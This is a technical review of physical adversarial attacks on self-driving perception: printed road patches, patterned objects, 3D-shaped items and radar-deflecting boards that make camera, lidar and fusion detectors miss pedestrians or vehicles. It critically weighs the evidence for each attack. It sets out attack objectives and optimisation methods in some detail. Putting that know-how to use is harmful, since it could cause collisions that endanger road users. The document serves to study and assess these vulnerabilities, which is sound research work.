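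Sato and colleagues included this feedback in the computation. They started from a recorded drive without a patch and converted each frame into a top-down view, where they could insert the pattern at a fixed place on the road. They ran the lane-centering software on the altered frame and used a simple motion model to calculate where the resulting steering command would take the car. They shifted and rotated the next top-down view to match the new position, converted it back into a camera image and repeated the process. They optimised the pattern over the whole sequence.

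The researchers tested the method on 40 recorded clips, trying to steer the car both left and right in each. For comparison, they computed patches by averaging over random positions and angles in a single frame.

| Length of road available for the patch | Success with modelled motion | Success with single-frame averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% |
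| 36 m | 100% | 50% |

So random variation was a poor substitute for modelling how one view leads to the next. Patches made with this modelling still succeeded in 95% of cases when the car's actual path differed from the predicted one by an average of 1 metre.

These patches were 5.4 metres wide, and the longest covered almost 40 times the area of Cheng and colleagues' sheet. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well a small sheet would work in front of a moving car. The feedback would also differ for a hidden pedestrian. A car that fails to brake keeps approaching, so the sheet grows in the image until its near edge drops out of view. To cause a collision, the pattern would have to hide the pedestrian at all of these sizes, or the tracker would have to lose the person early enough that a later detection comes too late.

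### Colour, light and blur

A printer can't produce every colour on a screen, and the camera changes the printed colours again. Yan and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty to the objective:

(μ − 0.5)² + max(0, σ_min − σ) + λ·‖∇p‖².

The first term keeps the average brightness μ near the middle of the range from 0 to 1. The second requires a minimum variation σ, so the pattern doesn't fade to a uniform grey. The third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which printing and photography tend to blur. The penalty discourages patterns that are hard to print, but it contains no measurements of a real printer or camera.

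Sato and colleagues printed shades of grey, photographed them with the camera that OpenPilot uses, and recorded how each intended shade appeared in the image. They could then print whichever shade would produce the one they wanted in the image. A mapping like this applies to one combination of printer and camera, and it can change with the light.

Researchers usually model light by changing the brightness or contrast of the whole patch. On a real road, a pedestrian's shadow may cover half the sheet, low sun may reflect from it, and rain may darken the paper. The material can matter as much as the printed colour. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes patches for traffic signs that take effect only when headlights shine on them. A uniform change in brightness can't represent such effects.

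Blur removes fine detail, especially along the direction of travel. In the example with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel at a distance of 7 metres covers 0.7 centimetres of the sheet's width but 3.3 centimetres of its length. A car travelling at 30 km/h moves 8 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears the pattern over another two or three pixels. Sato and colleagues included blur in their optimisation. Cheng and colleagues don't list it among their random changes, and their printed test had no motion blur because the tripod and sheet were both stationary.

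### Dirt, obstruction and removal

Tyres and shoes would dirty and tear a paper sheet, and people crossing the road would cover parts of it. Zhu and colleagues prepare for missing parts by blanking out a random square of the pattern during optimisation, which should prevent the effect from depending on one small area. Without this step, the mAP of three attacked detectors rose by only 0.002 to 0.010. But they tested complete patches on image files, so the figures don't show how much the step helps when dirt or a foot covers part of a real sheet.

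Editing image files can also put the patch in front of objects that should cover it. Cheng and colleagues insert the projected patch with the same kind of mask as in their sensitivity maps, and their formula has no term for people in front of it. If someone walks between the camera and the sheet, the formula puts the pattern over their legs, whereas a real sheet would stay under their shoes. This could exaggerate the effect of a ground patch in those frames, because the pattern covers part of the person.

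A sheet also has to stay in place long enough for a car to reach it. To make their patches less conspicuous, Sato and colleagues used only shades of grey, kept the pattern darker than the lane lines and redrew any lines the patch covered. They then showed 100 people recruited online a series of images from the driver's view and asked whether they would take over the steering. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 15% would have taken over for the two fainter patterns, and the share was similar for a patch with no pattern. Even for the strongest pattern, the share was below 25% one second before the car would leave its lane.

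These participants looked at still images, and the researchers had excluded anyone who wanted to take over before seeing a patch. They also answered as drivers, so we can't tell from their answers whether a pedestrian or a road worker would report or remove a strange sheet. A colourful pattern might attract more attention than grey stains. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disguise their pattern as dirt or rust, but they report no test of this. Other researchers have designed posters that resemble ordinary road surfaces.

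### A ladder of evidence

Experiments on ground patches can be ordered by how much of this chain from the printed sheet to the moving car they include, and each kind of test has its own gaps.

| Test | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edited dataset | Real camera and lidar recordings | The effect of printing, light and lenses on the pattern |
| Simulator | Artificial sensor data and, if the software controls the car, its reactions | Real materials, light and sensor errors |
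| Printed patch with a camera | Real print, light and optics | Matching lidar data and the car's motion |
| Printed patch with the full sensor set | Camera and lidar data from the same people and sheet | Motion, steering and braking, if the car is stationary |
| Printed patch with a moving vehicle | The whole chain from the sheet to the brakes | Roads, weather and vehicles outside the test |

A test on an edited dataset can cover hundreds of frames with little effort, but the choice of measure affects how dangerous the result appears. Cao and colleagues point out that a patch can lower mAP by breaking a pedestrian's box into several smaller ones. These boxes may all be scored as wrong, although a car would probably still brake for them. They propose counting an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian in the image has no overlapping box.

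This measure is strict for each person but more lenient for crowds. If a patch hid each of five pedestrians independently with a probability of 20%, it would hide at least one of them, and so count as successful, in 67% of images. The measure also applies to boxes in a flat image. In a 3D system, a box that overlaps the pedestrian in the image could still be at the wrong distance.

In a simulator, researchers can let the attacked software drive the car. Sato and colleagues did this with OpenPilot, and the simulated car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions, although the patch was now 70 metres long. Cheng and colleagues used a simulator only to generate camera and lidar data for the detector. The detector's output did not control a car, so their test measured missed pedestrians, not collisions.

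For their printed test, Cheng and colleagues replaced the front camera's images in 30 recorded frames with their phone photographs of the three volunteers, and kept the other five camera views and the lidar data. The lidar data therefore came from the pedestrians in the recording, who stood in roughly the same places as the volunteers, and the lidar never scanned the printed sheet. A flat sheet hardly changes the measured distances, but it may reflect the laser more or less strongly than asphalt, and many lidars record the strength of the reflection.

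This test compared a road with the sheet to the same road without it. It did not include a plain sheet of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. Zhu and colleagues included such controls in their tests on image files. One detector's mAP was 0.589 with a grey patch and 0.601 with random noise, but 0.236 with the computed pattern. They also tested printed patches, but present those results as example pictures without success rates, and their detectors used only camera images.

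Sato and colleagues tested the print and the moving car separately. They built a paper road at 1:12 scale and filmed it with OpenPilot's camera. The patch was supposed to produce a steering command of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the printed version produced 24.5 degrees. The command stayed between 20 and 24 degrees at 12 light levels, the brightest equivalent to midday under an overcast sky. They did not test the patch in direct sunlight.

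To test whether false lane lines would make a real car crash, they drove a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes beside the lane. They replaced the lane detector's output with false lane lines recorded in the simulator, so there was no patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten without it. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged.

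The miniature shows that a printed pattern can produce the false steering command, and the drive shows that false lane data can cause a crash. To connect these results, we have to assume that a full-size patch would work on a real road in front of a moving camera. There is less evidence for a ground patch that hides a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues went no further than testing a printed sheet in front of a stationary camera, and did not test a complete vehicle because of the cost and the danger.

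## What the ground-patch experiments measured

Cheng and colleagues tested ground patches in edited recordings, in a simulator and with a printed sheet. Of the six fusion models, only the two versions of BEVFusion proved vulnerable. They used only one of these, BEVFusion-PKU, in the simulator and printed-sheet tests.

The paper's abstract claims more broadly that the attacks compromised all six fusion models and the camera-only model BEVFormer. This is true of patches attached to the target itself, such as a sheet on the back of a vehicle, but not of ground patches. The paper also gives a fall in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and later attributes it to both vulnerable models, but those figures are for BEVFusion-PKU alone. For BEVFusion-MIT, mAP fell from 0.886 to 0.553.

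Cheng and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in May 2024. They had already published the same figures for the two BEVFusion models in a first version in April 2023. The models they attacked date from 2021 and 2022.

### Results on recorded data

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues used the 490 frames of the nuScenes scene at the traffic light, with the 2-by-2.5-metre sheet lying 7 metres ahead of the car. They optimised the pattern on the first 245 frames in 1,000 steps of five frames each, so each frame was used about 20 times. This took about 3.1 hours on a single graphics processor. They then inserted the finished pattern into the other 245 frames and measured AP for cars, trucks, buses, trailers, barriers, pedestrians and bicycles.

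| Model | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Pedestrian AP without patch | Pedestrian AP with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.990 | 0.242 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.989 | 0.337 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
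| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.605 |

Pedestrian AP fell by 76% for BEVFusion-PKU and by 66% for BEVFusion-MIT. The patch also lowered the AP of every other class in both models. For BEVFusion-PKU, the AP for cars fell from 0.453 to 0.136 and the AP for trailers from 0.991 to 0.239. Barriers had the smallest drop, from 0.898 to 0.611.

Pedestrian AP stayed the same to three decimal places in the other four fusion models, which were object-sensitive according to their sensitivity maps. BEVFormer is also object-sensitive, but its pedestrian AP fell by 7%. The experiment used one scene and no repeated runs, so we can't tell whether that small fall is a real effect.

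The researchers had full access to every model, so the four failures are not simply cases of a patch that didn't transfer. But a longer search, or one that started from a different pattern, might still find a ground patch that works on these models.

In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues let the optimisation choose the patch's position in a single image as well as its pattern. The patch impaired both DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU, but it covered moving objects as well as the background, so nobody could lay it on a road. The experiment shows that DeepInteraction can be attacked through the camera, but it gives no evidence that a patch on bare road is enough.

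A fall in AP from 0.990 to 0.242 doesn't mean that BEVFusion-PKU missed 76% of the pedestrians. If it made no false reports and placed every box accurately, an AP of 0.242 under the nuScenes definition would correspond to finding about 32% of them. If the patch also caused false reports or shifted some boxes, the model found more than that. The researchers don't report the share of pedestrians missed or how long each one stayed undetected, although both matter more to a planner than AP does.

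### One scene for training and testing

The training and test halves of the recording are not fully independent. Caesar and colleagues give the length of a nuScenes scene as 20 seconds, while Cheng and colleagues give it as about a minute, so the 490 frames are only 0.04 to 0.12 seconds apart. The first test frame comes almost immediately after the last training frame and probably shows the same people in nearly the same places. The result is still evidence that a patch can keep working at one junction for 10 to 30 seconds after the last training frame.

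Cheng and colleagues write that their test scenes contain 375 frames with varied roads, objects and times of day. That number equals the 245 test frames for the ground patch plus 130 from a second scene, which they used for patches attached to a vehicle. So the variety comes from two scenes, and only one had a ground patch.

That scene was also unusually easy for the models. BEVFusion-PKU's mAP without the patch was 0.824, compared with 0.679 on the nuScenes benchmark, and nearly all the fusion models' pedestrian APs were about 0.99. The people may have been few, close and clearly visible. The scene may also have been in the models' training data, a possibility the researchers don't address. Where the starting AP was that high, the patch can't have removed only pedestrians whom the model could barely detect.

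Using a single scene is easier to defend given the attack Cheng and colleagues describe. Their attacker chooses a junction, records camera and lidar data there with their own vehicle, computes a pattern for that place and lays it on the road, so the pattern does not need to work at every junction.

The attacker's car and the victim's car would stop at slightly different points, and their cameras might be at different heights. In the experiment, one stationary car supplied both the training and the test frames. To test the stated attack, researchers would have to compute the pattern from one car's recording and try it on another car's.

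Because the attack is white-box, it also matters whether a patch transfers to other models. The paper reports no test of a patch computed on BEVFusion-PKU against BEVFusion-MIT or a retrained copy of BEVFusion-PKU. We therefore don't know whether a ground patch would still work after even a routine software update.

### The simulator test

Cheng and colleagues repeated the attack in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with virtual sensors arranged like those of nuScenes. They recorded a car at a junction without a patch, used the recording to compute a pattern for BEVFusion-PKU, and placed the pattern on the virtual road at the same size and distance as before. This time, the pedestrians in the test were different from those in the data used to compute the pattern, so the test was a better check of whether it works on new people.

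They ran the experiment at four simulated times of day, to vary the direction and strength of the light.

| Simulated time | Result without patch | Result with patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0.428 | 0.191 | 55% |
| 12:00 | 0.457 | 0.184 | 60% |
| 15:00 | 0.481 | 0.165 | 66% |
| 18:00 | 0.430 | 0.204 | 53% |

It is unclear what these numbers measure. The paper's text describes the fall from 0.457 to 0.184 as a fall in pedestrian AP, but its table labels the same two numbers mAP. Both labels would be correct if pedestrians were the only class in the simulated scene. If other classes were present, one label is wrong, and the result for pedestrians at the other three times is unknown.

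BEVFusion-PKU was also much less accurate in the simulator before the attack. If the numbers are pedestrian AP, it reached 0.457 at noon, less than half its value on the recorded scene. The researchers didn't retrain the model on simulated images, which were unlike those it had learned from, and a model may be easier to disturb when its images are unfamiliar. The similar losses at all four times of day suggest that the attack doesn't depend on one kind of light, but they are a poor guide to how large the loss would be on a real road. The researchers don't specify whether they computed a new patch for each time of day.

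This is the only ground-patch test in which they mention a moving car. They write that the model failed to detect pedestrians as the car approached the patch, but they give no speed and no results for successive distances. We therefore can't tell when the model stopped detecting the pedestrians or for how long.

### Three people and a printed sheet

For the printed test, Cheng and colleagues first photographed a real junction without a patch, computed a pattern for BEVFusion-PKU and printed it. To imitate the front camera in nuScenes, they used an iPhone 13 with a horizontal field of view of 70 degrees on a tripod 1.5 metres high. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with their photographs of the three volunteers.

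| Pedestrian | Mean score in original recording | Mean score in photographs without sheet | Mean score in photographs with sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.237 |
| Average | 0.673 | 0.672 | 0.217 |

Comparing the second and third columns of the table tests the effect of this substitution, which paired the volunteers' photographs with lidar data from other people. The average score was almost the same with the original images and with the photographs, so the mismatch had little effect by itself. It was also present in both sets of photographs, so it can't explain the fall to 0.217 on its own.

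Misalignment between the camera and lidar data could still have made the attack easier. If a volunteer stood 30 centimetres from the position in the lidar data, for example, the camera and lidar features would overlap less well on the grid. The model might still detect the person with a clean image but miss them once a patch disturbs the camera features further. Only a test in which both sensors record the same people could rule this out.

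All three people's mean scores were below the detection threshold of 0.3, but a mean doesn't show how often the software missed each person. If a person scored 0.15 in three-quarters of the frames and 0.42 in the rest, the mean would be about 0.22, and the software would still report the person in a quarter of the frames. A tracker might then keep the person in its list. The researchers give neither the individual scores nor the number of frames in which each person fell below the threshold.

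The outcome also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.3, a person who scored 0.217 would remain in the output. But the lower threshold would also let through more false reports, and an attacker who knew the new threshold could try to compute a stronger pattern.

The result in the table comes from photographs taken at 18:00. At 9:00, the pattern lowered the average score from 0.663 to 0.253, which is below the threshold by a smaller margin than at 18:00. The pattern therefore worked in two kinds of daylight. The paper reports no tests of the printed pattern at night, in rain or on a wet road.

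They defend using a phone by pointing out that a Tesla's cameras cost only about 65 dollars each, and that the phone matched the nuScenes camera in resolution and field of view. Price is a weak argument, because a phone may sharpen an image or adjust its exposure differently from a car's camera. But nothing suggests that the attack worked only because of the phone.

Unlike the dataset test, the printed test shows that the effect can survive printing and photography. The researchers printed a pattern only for BEVFusion-PKU, so the test doesn't show whether a printed patch would affect BEVFusion-MIT or the four models that resisted the digital patch.

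### Distance and angle

Cheng and colleagues also varied the distance of the patch from the car, again on recorded data and with BEVFusion-PKU. They used a patch of 3 by 5 metres, three times the area of the one in the main test. The last column below comes from the earlier flat-road calculation, not from their paper, and assumes a camera 1.5 metres high with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Distance to sheet | Loss of mAP | Loss of pedestrian AP | Calculated size in image (pixels) |
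|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 m | 65% | 48% | 86,000 |
| 7.5 m | 63% | 62% | 68,000 |
| 8.0 m | 70% | 76% | 54,000 |
| 8.5 m | 71% | 66% | 44,000 |
| 9.0 m | 59% | 52% | 36,000 |
| 9.5 m | 9% | 17% | 30,000 |
| 10.0 m | 0.3% | 1% | 26,000 |

The attack worked up to 9 metres but had almost stopped working by 9.5 metres. The researchers suggest that a more distant patch has less influence because it covers fewer pixels. This is surely part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for such a sudden change. The attack hardly weakens between 7 and 9 metres, even though the patch loses more than half its pixels, yet most of the effect disappears between 9 and 9.5 metres, when the patch loses only about 16% more.

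In the main test, a sheet of 2 by 2.5 metres placed 7 metres away caused a 76% loss of pedestrian AP. With the same example camera, that sheet covers about 23,000 pixels and is 79 pixels high. The larger sheet at 10 metres covers slightly more pixels and is 80 pixels high, yet it had almost no effect. This comparison doesn't depend on the assumed focal length or camera height, because changing either would scale both sheets equally in the image.

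Something other than size must therefore matter, possibly how the researchers made the patches. They don't state whether they computed a new pattern for each distance or moved one pattern along the road. If they moved one pattern, the sudden failure could show how far it can be from its intended position before it stops working. In that case, an attacker who computed a pattern for 10 metres might do much better.

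Position in the scene could matter too. A patch that lies farther away is next to different people and vehicles, and its features end up in different cells of the top-down grid. AP for cars, trucks, buses and trailers, which the researchers combined into one group, also changed abruptly with distance, falling by 84% with the patch at 8 metres but by only 3% at 8.5 metres.

Chance in the optimisation may be another factor. At 7 metres, the larger sheet reduced pedestrian AP by 48%, compared with 76% for the smaller one in the main test. The researchers say they kept all other settings the same. A larger sheet gives the optimisation more area to work with, so it should be able to do at least as well. Its weaker result suggests that separate runs can produce patches of quite different strength. The researchers report one figure for each setting and no measure of the spread between runs.

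For these reasons, 9 metres is only the limit found with one model in one scene, and a ground patch could still be harmful beyond it. To learn how far the attack can reach, we would need patches optimised separately for each distance, with several runs at each.

The viewing-angle test has the same weakness. The researchers placed the 3-by-5-metre sheet 8 metres ahead and rotated it on the road by up to 15 degrees in either direction.

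| Rotation of sheet | Loss of mAP | Loss of pedestrian AP |
|---|---|---|
| −15° | 50% | 77% |
| −10° | 68% | 61% |
| −5° | 49% | 76% |
| 0° | 70% | 76% |
| 5° | 66% | 55% |
| 10° | 48% | 76% |
| 15° | 69% | 74% |

The patch lowered pedestrian AP by more than half at every angle tested. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it works best without rotation, but a 15-degree rotation reduced mAP by almost as much, and the losses rise and fall without a clear trend. Like the distance results, they may partly reflect chance. The results show that an attacker needn't align the sheet perfectly with the lane, but the rotations were too small to show whether the same sheet would work on a car arriving from a side street.

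### Replications and later work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the ground-patch results. There also appears to be no test from 2025 or 2026 in which a camera and a lidar recorded the same people and the same printed ground patch together. All the evidence that a ground patch can hide pedestrians from a camera-lidar fusion model therefore comes from one research group.

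Resources are unlikely to be the main obstacle to repeating the dataset test. Cheng and colleagues published their code, the attacked models are public, and one patch takes a few hours to compute. Other researchers could repeat the test at twenty junctions without fieldwork.

Physical tests are harder, and Khan and colleagues found that only 15 of the 48 studies they examined included real-world testing. They explain that road tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented cars, which most university laboratories don't have, and that few research groups combine expertise in sensors, machine learning and vehicle engineering. However, a parked car would be enough to fill the most obvious gap in the printed test. Its camera and lidar could record volunteers or dummies with the computed sheet, with a plain sheet and with no sheet.

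The closest later work on printed road patterns, *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), presents AdvRoad, a method for making posters that look like ordinary road surface. According to Gupta and Passerone, these posters make camera-based 3D detectors report objects that don't exist, and the method works across different detectors and scenes and in physical tests. This supports the idea that a printed pattern on the road can influence 3D detection outside a single recording. But creating a false object at the poster's position is a different task from hiding a person beside the poster, and it doesn't involve a lidar measurement of that person.

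*SABER* (2025) is closer in one respect, because it uses an object placed in the surroundings to disrupt the detection of other vehicles. Gupta and Passerone report that the object consistently impaired several detectors that use a top-down grid, and they attribute this to the detectors' heavy reliance on the surrounding scene. This result is independent evidence that an adversarial object can affect detections elsewhere. It also means BEVFormer's resistance to one ground patch shouldn't be taken as typical of camera-only models. *SABER* did not test whether lidar data would prevent the effect.

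*AdvMTO* attacks camera-lidar fusion with a traffic cone that the researchers inserted digitally into nuScenes recordings, aiming to hide the cone itself. When they changed only its appearance in the front camera and kept the lidar data clean, the mean score for the cone fell from 0.443 to 0.372 with BEVFusion and from 0.543 to 0.049 with DeepInteraction. The order of vulnerability was reversed in the ground-patch test, where DeepInteraction lost nothing. DeepInteraction's large loss in the cone test fits its classification as object-sensitive.

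The cone experiment was also much broader than the ground-patch test. It used 919 placements in 436 scenes, divided into separate sets for computing the attack, choosing the best version and testing it. A ground-patch study with the same design would show whether the effect on BEVFusion extends beyond the one junction in the recorded data. It would still use edited files, and *AdvMTO* likewise leaves tests with real cameras and lidar to future work.

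## Other printed or placed objects that make fused perception miss people and vehicles

A ground patch changes only the camera image and never touches the person it hides. Other researchers have dropped one or both restrictions by putting patterns on the target itself, placing objects near it, shaping objects to mislead the lidar as well, or adding metal surfaces that deflect radar.

Khan and colleagues examined 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 that cover 20 attack methods, but only a few of them target fusion. Laser spoofing differs from attacks with objects because the attacker fires pulses at the lidar to add or remove points, and *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* lists the two separately.

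### Patches attached to the target

Patches attached to the target worked on all six fusion models that Cheng and colleagues attacked, including the four that had resisted the ground patch. A patch on a vehicle lowered the vehicle's mean detection score across the six models from 0.728 to 0.156.

A patch on the target vehicle can disrupt detection more easily than one on the road because its pixels lie inside the part of the image that the model matches to the laser points on that vehicle. The disturbance doesn't have to spread from elsewhere in the image. Object-sensitive models therefore offer no protection against such a patch.

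The evidence for pedestrians is limited to the check on two people in one scene. An attacker would also have to get the pattern onto people's clothes or something they carry, so attacking strangers would be much harder than laying a sheet on the road.

### A patterned cylinder near other vehicles

*SABER* uses a cylinder 2 metres high and 60 centimetres across, with a computed pattern on its surface, to hide nearby vehicles. The researchers computed the pattern on 28,130 nuScenes frames and tested it on 6,019 others, so it had to work in new scenes.

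The four target models, BEVDet, BEVDet4D, BEVFormer and GeoBEV, detect objects from camera images alone, so none is a fusion model. GeoBEV learned from lidar data, but only during training.

| Model | mAP without cylinders | mAP with plain grey cylinders | mAP with patterned cylinders | Loss of detected vehicles due to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 45% |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 44% |
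| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 25% |
| GeoBEV | 0.430 | 0.391 | 0.226 | 45% |

The grey cylinders show how much harm comes from blocking part of the view, and the patterned ones did far more. However, these results come from scenes with up to 15 cylinders, each 10 centimetres from the rear corner of a vehicle. When the researchers put a single cylinder at a random place 7 to 27 metres from the car, BEVDet's mAP fell from 0.300 with a grey cylinder to 0.243 with a patterned one, and it detected 18% fewer vehicles. With ten cylinders, it detected 79% fewer.

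The ground patch had hardly affected BEVFormer, but the pattern on these cylinders reduced its mAP by 40%. So a model that Cheng and colleagues classed as object-sensitive can still miss vehicles because of objects that don't touch them. The cylinders had the advantage of being numerous and close to their targets, though closeness may matter less than expected. With a cylinder computed for a distance of half a metre from its target, BEVDet lost 44% of its vehicle detections at that distance and 40% at 3 metres.

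Optimising only the cylinder's shape lowered BEVDet's mAP from 0.263 to 0.252, while optimising only its colours lowered it to 0.136. Lidar hardly registers colour, so a fusion model would still receive normal laser points from the vehicles nearby. It might therefore keep detecting them, or the disturbed camera features might outweigh the laser points, as they did in BEVFusion with the ground patch. Testing the same cylinders on BEVFusion would show which happens.

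In the physical test, the researchers used a printed cylinder and turned a single camera on a tripod in six directions to imitate the cameras on a car. For BEVDet, they show example pictures but give no success rates. In one picture, the detections also changed in a camera view that did not include the cylinder. This single example is weak evidence that a shared top-down grid can carry a disturbance from one part of the scene to another.

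### A road poster that creates false vehicles

The road posters in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* cause the opposite error, making the detector report vehicles that aren't there. They measure 2 by 4 metres. To make them look like asphalt, the researchers photographed roads from a drone and cropped more than 2,000 pieces of road surface from the pictures. They then trained two networks against each other, one to generate posters and the other to distinguish them from real road surfaces. The posters had to fool both the second network and the vehicle detector. Finally, the researchers adjusted the poster to the scene where it would lie.

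The researchers inserted posters into 1,000 recorded frames, at two places in each, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

| Detector | Success with ResNet backbone | Success with Swin backbone |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D | 49.1% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer | 44.5% | 37.3% |

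Random patterns succeeded in at most 8% of attempts. Even a poster with a photograph of a real vehicle did worse than the computed pattern on every detector. But the researchers counted every object with a score above 0.1, and fewer false vehicles would pass the 0.3 threshold that Cheng and colleagues used.

Swin backbones did not make these detectors more vulnerable, although Cheng and colleagues suspect that Swin lets a ground patch disturb distant objects. The two results are compatible because a false vehicle appears at the poster, so the pattern doesn't need to influence other parts of the image. Still, the comparison shows that Swin isn't generally weaker against road patterns.

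All the attacked detectors used only cameras. In a fusion model, the lidar would measure flat road where the false vehicle is supposed to be, and the experiment doesn't show whether the camera or lidar data would determine the model's output.

### Objects that also change the lidar data

If an attacker replaces the printed sheet with a solid object, the object's shape determines where the laser points land, so the attacker can compute a shape that makes the lidar features misleading too. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early attack of this kind, MSF-ADV. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) describes it as a 3D-printed object designed to escape both sensors at once.

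The method represents the object's surface as a mesh, a net of small triangles, and moves the corners of the triangles step by step. In the version that Yang and colleagues used in 2025, the computation minimises

detection score + roughness + change of shape.

The roughness term penalises corners that lie far from the average of their neighbours, which keeps the surface smooth enough to 3D print. The last term keeps the object close to its original shape, so it looks less suspicious.

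Yang and colleagues combined such an object with a printed pattern. They attached both to each target, using the pattern to mislead the cameras and the shaped object to mislead the lidar. On a vehicle, the pattern went on the back and the object on the roof. They tested the attack on DAL, a camera-lidar fusion model, using over a hundred vehicles and pedestrians in the CARLA simulator.

| Data under attack | DAL's AP for cars | DAL's AP for pedestrians |
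|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Camera images and lidar data | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With both sensors under attack, DAL's AP for pedestrians fell to zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that attacking the cameras alone is not enough, but they give no results for DAL without an attack, so we can't tell how much harm the printed patterns did by themselves. In the same simulator, the camera-only BEVDet reached an AP of just 0.14 for pedestrians before any attack. DAL's AP may also have started low, in which case its fall to zero was small in absolute terms.

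They also claim in their abstract that an attack computed on DAL transfers to BEVFusion, another fusion model, but they give no figures for this. The only transfer they measured was from BEVDet4D to BEVFormer, whose AP for pedestrians fell from 0.13 to 0.03. This is good evidence that attacks can transfer between different network designs. But BEVDet4D uses only cameras, so the result doesn't show that an attack computed on one fusion model works on another.

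In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), Tu, Li and colleagues put a computed object on a vehicle's roof. According to *SABER*, such early studies of camera-lidar fusion tested only single camera views but showed that changing the image was an efficient way to attack it.

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues later tested the same kind of rooftop object against separate camera and lidar detectors. The camera detector found the vehicle in 1% of cases and the lidar detector found it in 51%. If a system accepts any object that either detector finds, this rooftop object would fail to hide the vehicle about half the time.

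### Past frames and the adversarial cone

Besides the latest measurements, BEVFusion uses past lidar sweeps, and BEVFormer keeps a memory of earlier camera images. To account for this, *AdvMTO* models its traffic cone as about 16,000 small coloured discs and uses them to compute the camera image and laser points that the sensors would have recorded from each past position of the car.

The researchers first optimised the cone's colours for each detector. For the two fusion models, they then chose the most effective of 12 deformations, each moving the surface by at most 10 centimetres. To measure each sensor's contribution, they replaced the ordinary cone's data with the altered cone's in one sensor at a time.

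| Data from the altered cone | Mean score with BEVFusion | Mean score with DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Lidar only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.180 | 0.017 |

Changing the lidar data lowered BEVFusion's score more than changing the image did, while for DeepInteraction changing the image had a far larger effect. Two models that use the same sensors can therefore have opposite weaknesses. Random colours that changed the cone's appearance by a similar amount lowered neither model's score, so the effect came from the computed pattern.

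The researchers also adapted MSF-ADV to make a single cone for all scenes. At a threshold of 0.3, the adapted attack hid the cone in 73% of cases with DeepInteraction but only 3% with BEVFusion. Their own altered cone succeeded in 100% of cases with DeepInteraction and 81% with BEVFusion. MSF-ADV originally computed a new object for each scene, so using one cone for all scenes is a hard test for it, and the low BEVFusion figure doesn't show how well the original attack works.

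Past frames can help a detector if the pattern appears suddenly. BEVFormer's mean score was 0.239 when its memory contained images of an ordinary cone and only the latest image showed the altered one. The score fell to 0.103 when the altered cone was in the earlier images too. Memory gives less protection against an object standing in the road, because the object affects every frame that shows it.

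Past lidar sweeps matter mainly to researchers who edit recordings. If they copy the cone's current laser points into the earlier sweeps instead of recomputing them, BEVFusion misses the altered cone in only 59% of cases instead of 82%. A real attacker doesn't face this problem, because the lidar would measure the real cone correctly in every sweep. Digital tests that handle past sweeps incorrectly can make an attack seem weaker than it is.

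The results apply only to the 181 of 450 test placements in which all three detectors had recognised the cone before the attack. The researchers placed the cones about 6.5 metres ahead of the car. In a separate test with cones computed for several viewing angles, BEVFormer's score was 0.068 at this distance but 0.596 at 10 metres, while BEVFusion's score continued to fall. So for some models, a pattern computed for one distance can fail a few metres farther away. This may also have happened in the distance test of the ground patch, if Cheng and colleagues moved one pattern along the road.

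### Boards that also deflect radar

Zhu and colleagues added radar, the third sensor. Their object is a piece of cardboard with metal foil and a printed colour pattern, which a drone holds near the target vehicle. Radar detects a vehicle by its echo and discards echoes too weak to stand out from the background. Smooth metal reflects radar waves like a mirror, so a tilted sheet of foil can send part of the signal away from the radar and leave the echo too weak to detect.

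A board's position matters most for the lidar, because it determines where extra laser points appear and which of the vehicle's own points the board blocks. The attacker therefore searches for positions that lower the lidar detector's score, favouring those where a board could also strongly affect the camera and radar. The attacker then adjusts the boards' angles and colours and removes any parts that contribute little.

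The researchers tested the boards with a real car, which approached the target vehicle from 30 metres to 5 metres while its camera, lidar and radar recorded the scene. A separate detector processed each sensor's data, as in decision-level fusion. The researchers counted the vehicle as detected if any of the three detectors found it, which is the hardest rule for an attacker to defeat.

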